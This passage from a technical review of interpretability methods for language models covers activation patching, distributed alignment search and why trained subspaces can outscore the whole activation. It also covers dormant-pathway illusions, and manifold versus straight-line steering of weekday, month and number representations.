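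The objection to the second experiment, on facts, is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce the other fact's answer. Wu and colleagues expect that many directions could do this but few would work for other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new prompts.

The two teams hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, their DAS direction changed 70 per cent of answers in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the perceptron. They also concluded that the perceptron contains hardly any information about name position. Wu and colleagues thank Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft, and Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, also co-authored the version that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR 2024.

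Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful patch does not prove that the model uses the patched subspace. Wu and colleagues showed that a large ignored part does not prove an illusion, and that the experiment on facts is weak evidence. Neither paper measures how many published subspaces depend on dormant pathways.

### Harmless and harmful departures

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues study what happens when a patch creates an activation that no natural input produces. They prove that such activations are almost unavoidable when one patches individual coordinates. For example, if January is at (1, 0) and April is at (0, 1), patching April's second coordinate into January gives (1, 1). This point is √2 times as far from the circle's center as the months are, at an angle between February and March. Copying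 both coordinates avoids this particular problem.

A departure is harmless, in their terms, if later computations give the same result with or without it. It is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They give an example with an activation of four numbers and three later units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

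- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The steering vector is the average activation of class A minus that of class B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
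| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B inputs into A. In the first case, it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. In the second, it works through unit 1, which also responds to natural A inputs. The two cases can't be distinguished from the output alone.

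Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim being made. The hidden pathway is no problem if the claim is only that adding the vector produces class A, but it is misleading if the claim is that the network normally recognises class A this way. The same distinction clarifies the dispute over the toy network. The patched activation (3, 2, 1) and the natural activation (5, 0, 5) give the same output, so the difference between them is harmless to a claim about the output weights as a whole, but it matters for a claim about which unit carries the signal. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they add that a patch that looks harmless on some prompts may change the answer on others.

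In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test with known answers by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the patch had depended on them.

DAS easily found the pathways when they were simpler to use than the model's own mechanism. In a task on choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mostly on them, for the three types that push individual neurons outside their natural range. In a task on matching verbs to subjects, the share ranged from 0.2 to 7 per cent in GPT-2 Small and from 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. All these patches were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as the safer place for DAS, so patching there does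 not guarantee that DAS will avoid these pathways.

A patch can stay close to natural activations and still work through a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen think this may be because a small push is enough to trigger a hidden pathway.

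They then looked for the same problem in unmodified models by restricting later neurons to their natural range and measuring how much of a patch's effect disappeared. At most 0.8 per cent of successful patches by standard methods, including DAS, depended heavily on neurons outside that range. The exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the leading principal component and the direction ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended on such neurons. But none of its 2,232 successes across three tasks in Pythia-6.9B did, which suggests that the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

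These low rates apply only to pathways that push individual neurons outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen tried the same check on their planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of the misleading successes of that kind, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every neuron stayed within range and only the combination of their values was unnatural.

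## Why trained subspaces can outscore the whole activation

The hardest baseline for a fitted circle to beat is a subspace of the same dimension that DAS has trained to produce the desired answers. A higher score for DAS doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the trained plane and that the circle only approximates it. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching a trained subspace often changes the answer more than patching the entire activation, even though the activation contains that subspace. Most of this excess comes from the training objective.

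### What the training rewards

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) use the common one-dimensional version of DAS. They train a direction to minimise cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log p over pairs of prompts, where p is the probability of the source answer after the patch.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on the source prompt. Patching the whole activation just before the output reproduces this probability, for a loss of 0.36. A direction that raises the probability to 0.95 has a loss of only 0.05, so training selects it, although the model never assigns that probability on the real prompt. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions for name positions to maximise the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

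PCA, probes and regressions choose a subspace without running the intervention, so they don't optimize the subspace for the intervention's score. This applies to the weekday circle of Engels and colleagues and, apart from the choice of periods, to the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Let δ again be the displacement from the base activation to the source activation, and let g be the gradient of the score, now taken halfway between the two. To first order, patching along a unit vector v changes the score by (gᵀv)(vᵀδ). Now take d perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_d that together span the activation space, and add up their effects:

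Σ (gᵀv_j)(v_jᵀδ) = gᵀ(Σ v_j v_jᵀ)δ = gᵀδ

The sum in brackets is the identity matrix, so the total is the first-order effect of patching the whole activation. Likewise, the first-order effects of patching a larger subspace and its orthogonal complement add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A subspace therefore has a larger effect than the whole activation exactly when patching its complement would move the score in the opposite direction.

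For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, with δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The second coordinate never differs between the prompts, but it affects the score.

| Patched part | Movement of the activation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of δ, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway between δ and g, (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| The remaining direction, (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

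The halfway direction gains its extra 0.21 by moving the second coordinate, which the source prompt does not change. It does not represent the concept any more purely than the direction of δ does.

To cover many pairs of prompts at once, Tanyel and Ayvaz define the matrix

M = average of (gδᵀ + δgᵀ)/2

The average effect of patching along v is then vᵀMv. This gives three results, all to first order:

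- The trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is the effect of whole-state patching.
- The largest eigenvalue is the effect of the best single direction, and the smallest is the effect of the worst.
- The sum of the k largest eigenvalues is the effect of the best k-dimensional subspace.

A random direction achieves 1/d of the trace of M on average, matching the k/d share for random k-dimensional subspaces. The model and the prompts determine M before training. The training objective then determines where a trained direction's value falls between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M.

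### Two possible answers

The range is easiest to calculate when every prompt has one of the same two answers and the patch replaces the activation at the last position after the last layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this site the readout. Only a normalisation and the conversion to logits follow the readout, so g points in almost the same direction for every pair. θ is the angle between g and the average displacement δ.

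A direction in the plane of δ and g, at an angle φ from δ, has an effect of |g||δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ). The whole activation has an effect of |g||δ| cos θ. The first expression is largest when φ = θ/2, where the product of the cosines is (1 + cos θ)/2, so

best direction / whole activation = (1 + cos θ)/(2 cos θ)

At 60 degrees the ratio is 1.5, and when cos θ = 0.2, or about 78 degrees, it is 3. Patching along δ alone or g alone has the same effect as patching the whole activation, and patching along any direction strictly between them has a larger effect. At 90 degrees, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has one, which is the geometry of the dormant-pathway illusion.

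In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the whole activation and the illusory direction both raise the output from 1 to 5. The formula is exact for this network because it is linear. The angle is about 72 degrees, so the best direction raises the output by 2.08 times as much as the whole activation does, to 9.3. Optimizing only for a larger output would select this direction.

A plane can beat the best single direction only when there are more than two answers, because with two, all the positive effect lies along one eigenvector. Suppose two pairs of prompts have perpendicular displacements, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each pair's gradient equals its displacement. Patching the whole activation then changes the score by 1 for each pair, while no single direction averages more than 0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in a task with twenty names. The best single direction they could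 find stayed below the whole activation in every model, but trained 16-dimensional subspaces exceeded the whole activation by 13 to 60 per cent.

Weekday questions have seven answers, so the two-answer ratio doesn't predict how a trained plane would score on them. It could score below the whole activation because it has too few dimensions, or above it because of its training objective, and these two effects could partly cancel.

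### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks cover grammar, sentiment, facts and names. Their score is the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. They report effects in units of the total effect, which is the change in this score when the source prompt replaces the base prompt. At the readout, whole-state patching produces exactly the total effect, because the model computes its answer from that activation alone.

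In one task, the model reads a short movie review and continues with "great" or "terrible". In the six smallest models, patching the direction that DAS trained with cross-entropy moved the answer by 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect. Over all tasks, each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. DAS significantly exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model.

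The researchers then trained DAS again with a different objective, keeping the starting directions, model, prompts and number of trained dimensions the same. When they minimised the squared difference between each pair's patched effect and its total effect, the patched effect differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0 per cent. A third objective, which matches the model's full next-token distribution on the source prompt, gave median patched effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect. Since only the objective changed, it accounts for most of the excess.

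In the two-answer tasks, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 times that of the whole activation. The angle, measured before training, predicted the best effect a search could find with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma 2 9B, which squashes its final logits and fits the first-order theory less well.

The most useful exceptions come from sentences in which the base answer is always "ever", a word to which the models assign very low probability there. Making an unlikely word even less likely barely reduces the cross-entropy loss. In 27 such cases, DAS failed to exceed the total effect, although some direction could have.

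Testing on new prompts removes any excess that comes from fitting particular training prompts, but not an overshoot common to all prompts. On new prompts about facts, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could. Counting changed answers, the measure Wu and colleagues prefer, can hide the excess completely. In 317 of the 1,103 cases, DAS and whole-state patching both produced the source answer for every pair, even though DAS moved the log odds further.

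### Sites inside the network

Most experiments on circles patch a single token at an early or middle layer. Whole-state patching there usually produces only part of the total effect, because the model also uses the other tokens. It can also exceed the total effect, as in Pythia-410m, where patching two words of the review produced as much as 122 per cent of it. The reference for a trained subspace is therefore the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, which Tanyel and Ayvaz measure directly.

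In the six smallest models, they measured this effect at 18,221 sites, each being one part of a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded it at 16,489 sites (90 per cent), where the median excess was 0.14 times the total effect.

They also used a reference that is harder to beat, which is the larger of the site's effect alone and the effect it added when they patched it together with one other part of the same layer. They included the second value because a site may matter only in combination with another part of the sentence. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", in multiples of the total effect.

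| Site | Whole activation, stronger reference | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

By layer 10, the activation at "cherished" contributes little to the answer, although the DAS column alone makes it look like the most important site before the readout.

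The last column shows how DAS gets its effect. Each attention head computes a score from a position's activation, and this score determines how much the head reads from that position. A trained direction can combine the part of the activation that differs between the prompts with a part that raises the score, so that later layers read more from the position than they normally would. Freezing attention keeps the attention weights at their values from the base run. This removes almost all of the excess at "cherished" and 58 per cent of it over all sites. Whole-state patching keeps 90 per cent of its summed effect when attention is frozen.

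At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even by the stronger reference. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect. They resemble dormant pathways in that the intervention changes the answer through a site that ordinarily has no measurable effect.

The training objective also matters inside the network. When the squared-error loss targeted the prompt's total effect, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching at a typical site, because that target is too high for a single site. When the same loss targeted the site's own whole-state effect, DAS came close to that effect. The difference between average activations, which requires no training, also stayed close. But the direction halfway between this difference and the average gradient, also untrained, produced 2.11 times the summed whole-state effect. The excess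 therefore depends on the direction, and training for a larger effect is one way to find a direction that produces it.

### Two published scores above the whole

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), ranks direction-finding methods by how strongly their patches change the answer on 29 grammar tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with the benchmark's whole-state patching baseline. The median score of DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740 entries.

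They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affected 19 tasks. When they fixed this and reran those tasks in five models, probes and differences of averages scored about the same as whole-state patching, while DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high. So the error had made some of the other methods look worse than they were, but it didn't explain why DAS outscored whole-state patching.

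As its own control, CausalGym subtracted the score on a task with arbitrary labels. After this subtraction, DAS had a median advantage over whole-state patching in only the two smallest of nine models. The high ranking of DAS is therefore weak evidence that it finds better directions than a probe does.

A second result is less clear. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) trained a direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b and reported a score of 109.8 per cent. Their code measured this score by patching every position of a layer, where patching the whole state gives exactly 100 per cent. But it trained the direction only at the adjective, so the direction was never optimized for the site where they measured the score.

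When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7 per cent, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4. Across seven models, the scores ranged from 79.0 to 198.8 per cent, and no interval lay entirely above 100. The interval for the highest score ran from 91.9 to 271.0, though it would have excluded 100 without a correction for the small number of prompts. The published 109.8 per cent is therefore weak evidence that this direction outscores the whole activation, and the evidence for inflation comes from the larger experiments.

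### Comparing a trained plane with a circle

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, using the stronger reference, and give its uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
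3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned subspace does, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

In every case, they also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, plus the runs that select the second part of the sentence. A subspace may carry less than the whole activation, so a ratio below one isn't evidence against a method.

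A circle should be judged by how closely its effect matches that of patching the whole state, rather than by how large its effect is. Suppose that patching the whole state moves the log odds by 4, patching the circle moves them by 3.4, and patching a plane trained with cross-entropy moves them by 7. The trained plane has the largest effect, but the circle comes much closer to the whole-state effect. A fairer comparison would train a plane to reproduce the whole-state effect of each pair, then measure how far the circle and the plane each miss that effect on new pairs.

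Researchers can also confine the search to a space that already contains the displacements. In one calculation by Tanyel and Ayvaz, with 2,048-dimensional activations and θ at 80 degrees, an unconfined direction can reach 3.38 times the effect of the whole activation. The expected limit falls to about 1.03 times when the search is confined to a space spanned by the direction of change and seven random directions. The five principal components around the weekday circle would be an obvious space for such a search, but they aren't random, so they might contain more of the gradient and leave more room for inflation.

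The theory doesn't cover patches that also replace the rest of the activation, such as the weekday patch of Engels and colleagues. It is a first-order approximation that works well at the readout but less well at earlier sites. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 of the 18,221 earlier sites, mostly through attention. The experiments inside the network trained only single directions, not planes, and all the models were base models. The stronger reference patches only the last token of each part of a sentence and combines at most two parts, so it can miss effects that need more tokens or parts. None of the tasks involves calendar arithmetic or addition, so it is still unknown how much DAS would inflate the effect of a weekday plane.

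### Non-linear maps that match anything

DAS rotates the activation before swapping coordinates, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a more general form that allows any invertible function in place of the rotation. The experimenter applies the function, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and applies the inverse. Such an alignment map could straighten a curved representation, which seems attractive for circles and helices.

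*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this freedom makes the test uninformative. If the map can be any invertible function, any neural network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak conditions. Two of these conditions explain most of the result. Different inputs must produce different activations, and at every layer some activation must exist for each possible output. A flexible enough map can then work out which input produced an activation and place the algorithm's variables in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, its inverse can return an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so in effect the map carries out the algorithm. The remaining conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough layers and neurons to mirror the algorithm's steps,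 and that it solves the task.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They compared three kinds of map: the unchanged neurons, a linear map like the one in DAS, and a reversible neural network. They measured how often the patched model gave the answer the algorithm predicts.

In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, algorithms that compute these equalities matched the network much less well in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, they matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the equalities disappeared. The most flexible maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even in networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that first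 copies the whole first vector, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, probably because the reversible network was too small.

The second task was to complete sentences with the right one of two names, in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one internal variable is the order of the names. Only the two largest models learn the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't solve the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own, though it was sometimes higher.

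When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the matches did not carry over and test accuracy was low. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Their result doesn't directly undermine the published circles and helices. Those lie in linear subspaces, and the researchers fitted short formulas for them to activations, not to patched outputs. The length of the formula matters because one with enough terms can fit any seven points perfectly, whether or not they form a circle. A constant plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 7, 7/2 and 7/3 would give the seven terms needed to do this for the weekdays, but the weekday circle uses only one cosine and one sine.

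Some non-linear maps are also harmless. Copying a weekday's angle while keeping the base activation's distance from the centre requires converting the plane's two coordinates into an angle and a radius. This conversion is non-linear, but it has nothing left to train once the plane and its centre are fixed. But a neural network trained on the patched answers to map activations onto a circle can learn to do the calendar arithmetic itself.

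An experimenter who uses such a network should train the same map on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the patches work there too, their success in the trained model isn't evidence of a circle. The experimenter should also hold out whole values, not just prompts, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with numbers. For weekdays, this means fitting the curve to six days, predicting where the seventh lies, and patching in the predicted point.

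## Steering along the curve or straight across it

Patching in a predicted point tests a curve at one place, while steering tests it along a whole path. In steering, the experimenter moves the activation from one value of a concept to another in small steps and records the output at each step. Linear steering follows the straight line between the two activations, and manifold steering follows the fitted curve. Both paths have the same endpoints, so if the experimenter treats the rest of the activation the same way in both, any difference in the outputs comes from the route and not from the subspace.

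### Two routes across a seven-point circle

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. For two days k steps apart, the straight path has length 2 sin(πk/7), its midpoint is cos(πk/7) from the centre, and the arc has length 2πk/7.

| Steps apart | Length of the straight path | Radius at its midpoint | Length of the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.62 | 1.80 |
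| 3 | 1.95 | 0.22 | 2.69 |

The arc stays at radius 1. The two routes almost coincide for neighbouring days, so the comparison depends on days that are further apart.

Even the linear readout that could explain the sweep by Engels and colleagues would give different outputs along the arc and the straight path. Suppose the day at angle φ gets a score of 5r cos(θ − φ) when the activation is at radius r and angle θ, and the model converts the seven scores to probabilities. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday have a probability of 48 per cent each. Halfway along the straight path, they have 29 per cent each, Monday and Thursday have 14 per cent each, and the other three days share the rest. The middle days also lead for less of the straight path. Monday leads for the first 36 per cent of it and Tuesday for the next 14 per cent, compared with 17 and 33 per cent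 of the arc. The outputs can therefore be smoother along the arc just because the days are arranged in a circle, even if later layers don't respond to the circle as such.

### Manifold steering in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They intervened at the last token of the prompt at layer 28 of 32, where the model has almost finished computing its answer. Their curve therefore represents the answer, whereas the circle that Engels and colleagues patched represents the day named in the question.

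1. They run PCA on the task's activations and keep 64 components.
2. They average the activations of all prompts that have the same answer. The average is called a centroid.
3. They draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the centroids in order. For weekdays and months, the spline closes into a loop.
4. For each pair of answers, they place 50 points along the spline between the two centroids and 50 along the straight line.
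5. They insert each point into 16 prompts and average the resulting output probabilities.

To measure how natural these outputs are, they fit another curve to the model's ordinary outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the concept's values, plus one for all other tokens. They average the lists for each answer and draw a spline through the averages, after taking square roots so that ordinary distances suit probabilities. The distance between a steered output p and a point q on this output curve is

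D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they overlap less. The energy of a path is the sum of the distances from each of its 50 points to the nearest point on the output curve. Lower energy means more natural outputs.

| Task | Number of answers | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
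| Months | 12 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 24 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 91 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Steering along the curve moved probability through the values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along the straight path made probability jump between non-neighbouring values, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept.

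For weekdays, the difference is small in absolute terms. Dividing the energies over 50 points gives a typical overlap of 0.993 along the curve and 0.982 along the straight path, where 1 means identical distributions. For ages, the overlaps are 0.90 and 0.76. The weekday figures include pairs of neighbouring days, for which the two paths hardly differ, so the gap must be larger in the middle of the longer paths.

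Linear steering overwrites the whole activation, while manifold steering overwrites only the part inside the 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation. This difference should not matter for weekdays or letters, which have only 49 and 48 prompts. Their activations vary in fewer than 64 directions, so the part outside the components is the same in every prompt. It could matter for months, with 84 prompts, and for ages, with 909. But the ratio is similar in all four tasks, so this difference is unlikely to explain most of the advantage.

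### Controls for the shape of the path

Wurgaft and colleagues compare the spline only with the straight line. They report no control with a random subspace, with the values in the wrong order, or with a different curve of the same length.

Of the three missing controls, the random subspace matters least, because the curved and straight paths already lie in the same small space. Each point on the weekday cubic spline is a weighted sum of the seven centroids, with weights that add up to 1, so the spline stays in the space of at most six dimensions that contains them, as does the straight path. The other two controls would be more useful. One is a spline through the same centroids in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday and so on, which would pass near the centre between them. The other is a curve of equal length, which the experimenter could make by bending the path from Monday to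 Thursday in a random direction perpendicular to the plane of the circle. This curve would have the arc's length and curvature, but its projection onto the weekday plane would still be the straight line, which comes within 0.22 of the centre.

The most informative comparison would be a path of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the unit circle this path has length 2.60, close to the arc's 2.69, and stays at least 0.90 from the centre. If its energy were as low as the spline's, the advantage of manifold steering would come from visiting the days in order rather than from following the curve between them.

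The energy may not be enough to answer that question for weekdays. No prompt in the task has an answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the output curve between the two days is also an interpolation, and a low energy there means that the two interpolations match. The comparison with the straight line is still good evidence that a path between distant days should pass near the days in between.

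### Recovering the curve from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, from one answer to another, and searched for activations that would produce it. They started from the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted it within the leading 32 principal components until the outputs matched the chosen path as closely as possible. They then measured how close the resulting activation path lay to the fitted activation curve, using an R² that equals 1 if the path lies exactly on the curve.

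| Task | R² of the optimised path | R² of the straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is stronger evidence than the energy alone, because the search moved towards the activation curve without using it. The agreement is only partial for ages, the task with the most values. The R² also measures only directions in which the fitted curve extends, so it misses any movement of the optimised path in other directions.

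For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty that kept the length of the activation vector close to the lengths at the two endpoints. If they measured length from the average activation, as is usual with PCA coordinates, the penalty would itself discourage a shortcut through the middle of a circle. The weekday search had no such penalty, so its result is the only one of the four without this possible confound.

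They extended the comparison to two-dimensional concepts by teaching Llama an arbitrary map within the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words over it. Steering along the surface fitted to the resulting activations moved the predicted position along a row or a column while leaving the other coordinate almost unchanged. Steering along straight paths again produced jumps. The grid is a useful complement to the calendar because the model could not have learned the grid's geometry from its training text.

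Another experiment used a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. Distances along its activation curve and its output curve have a correlation of 0.99, but much of this agreement follows from the method, because the researchers calculated the output probabilities from the distances between the activation and the centroid for each position. The predicted frames are better evidence. Steering along the curve produced frames of the car moving smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight path produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous.

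### A path learned without labels

The spline requires labelled answers, their order, and the knowledge that weekdays form a loop but letters don't. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them. They trained an encoder, a small network that maps an activation to a short list of numbers, so that distances between these lists match distances between the model's output probabilities. A steering path is the shortest route between two activations, using the encoder to measure length. The method still needs a list of the relevant words, such as the names of the seven days, but no labelled prompts.

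They used the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, with many wordings of each question, so their energies are not comparable with the earlier ones. In this study, the straight path and the labelled spline changed only 64 principal components, while the learned path replaced the whole activation. The last two columns give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

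| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Target, straight or spline | Target, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

When both paths are treated equally, the spline has no consistent advantage over the straight line. This is only weak evidence against Wurgaft and colleagues, because neither path steered the model well. On weekdays, fewer than 5 per cent of the points along either path made the name of a day the most likely next token. An intervention that barely changes the output can have low energy along any path. On months and ages, however, both paths always ended with the target as the top answer, and the straight path had slightly lower energy.

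The learned path is the most natural on weekdays and months but the least natural on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the encoder's geometry departs from the model's own as the number of answers grows. They also acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like, because only the learned path replaces the whole activation. When they restricted other versions of the encoder to the 64 components, none steered better than the straight line. They leave the obvious control, a straight path that replaces the whole activation, to later work.

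To check the encoder, they calculated the effect of each movement on the weekday outputs directly, through the last layers of the model. The resulting paths were almost the same, with points differing on average by 0.2 per cent of the distance between the endpoints. But two nearly straight paths would agree just as well, so the check supports the encoder as an approximation but does not show that the bend in its path matters.

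### A curve with real values in between

Weekdays are an awkward test of a continuous curve because no day falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that does have intermediate values, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100, and found that the activations formed a smooth, bent curve.

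They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight path, the predicted numbers had a mean near 500 but were far too spread out. Steering along a spline through the centroids kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. An even mixture of the two end distributions would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be 224.

The points on this curve correspond to prompts that the model can receive, so the comparison avoids the main problem with weekdays. However, Sarfati and colleagues present the steering results as plots without summary numbers and include no random-direction control. They also intervened after the last layer, where the activation curve is close to a copy of the output curve, so a bent path there reveals little about how earlier layers use the estimate.

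The model also produces wide spreads without steering. When the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predictions broadened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path gives the wrong output for a list with a steady mean of 500, but the model might produce a similar output on its own for other prompts.

### Seven regions of low sensitivity

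Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs between weekdays carry any meaning in the model. They fitted the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but mostly steered much earlier, at layer 2, on the token that names the day. Their sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", do not require a day as the answer. They added the difference between a point on the curve and the centroid of the sentence's own day, rather than inserting the point itself, which preserves everything else about the activation.

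Equal steps around the ring had very unequal effects. The output and the late activations hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 produced a much smoother response. After the intervention at layer 2, the contrast between the days and the arcs between them grew from layer to layer.

The Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in the layer-28 activation changes with each number in the layer-2 activation, confirmed the pattern. Its overall size had a low point at each of the seven weekdays. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

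| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The random direction is a useful control. In Llama and Mistral, the arcs are slightly more sensitive even to changes unrelated to the weekday, but the contrast is large only for movement along the ring. In GPT-2 XL it is the only direction with any clear contrast.

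Later layers in Llama and Mistral pull intermediate points towards one day or another. They do not simply read the angle off the plane, because a linear readout would have the same Jacobian everywhere. The earlier sweep by Engels and colleagues couldn't reveal this because they recorded only which day scored highest, and a smooth response and a stepped one can match on that measure at every angle.

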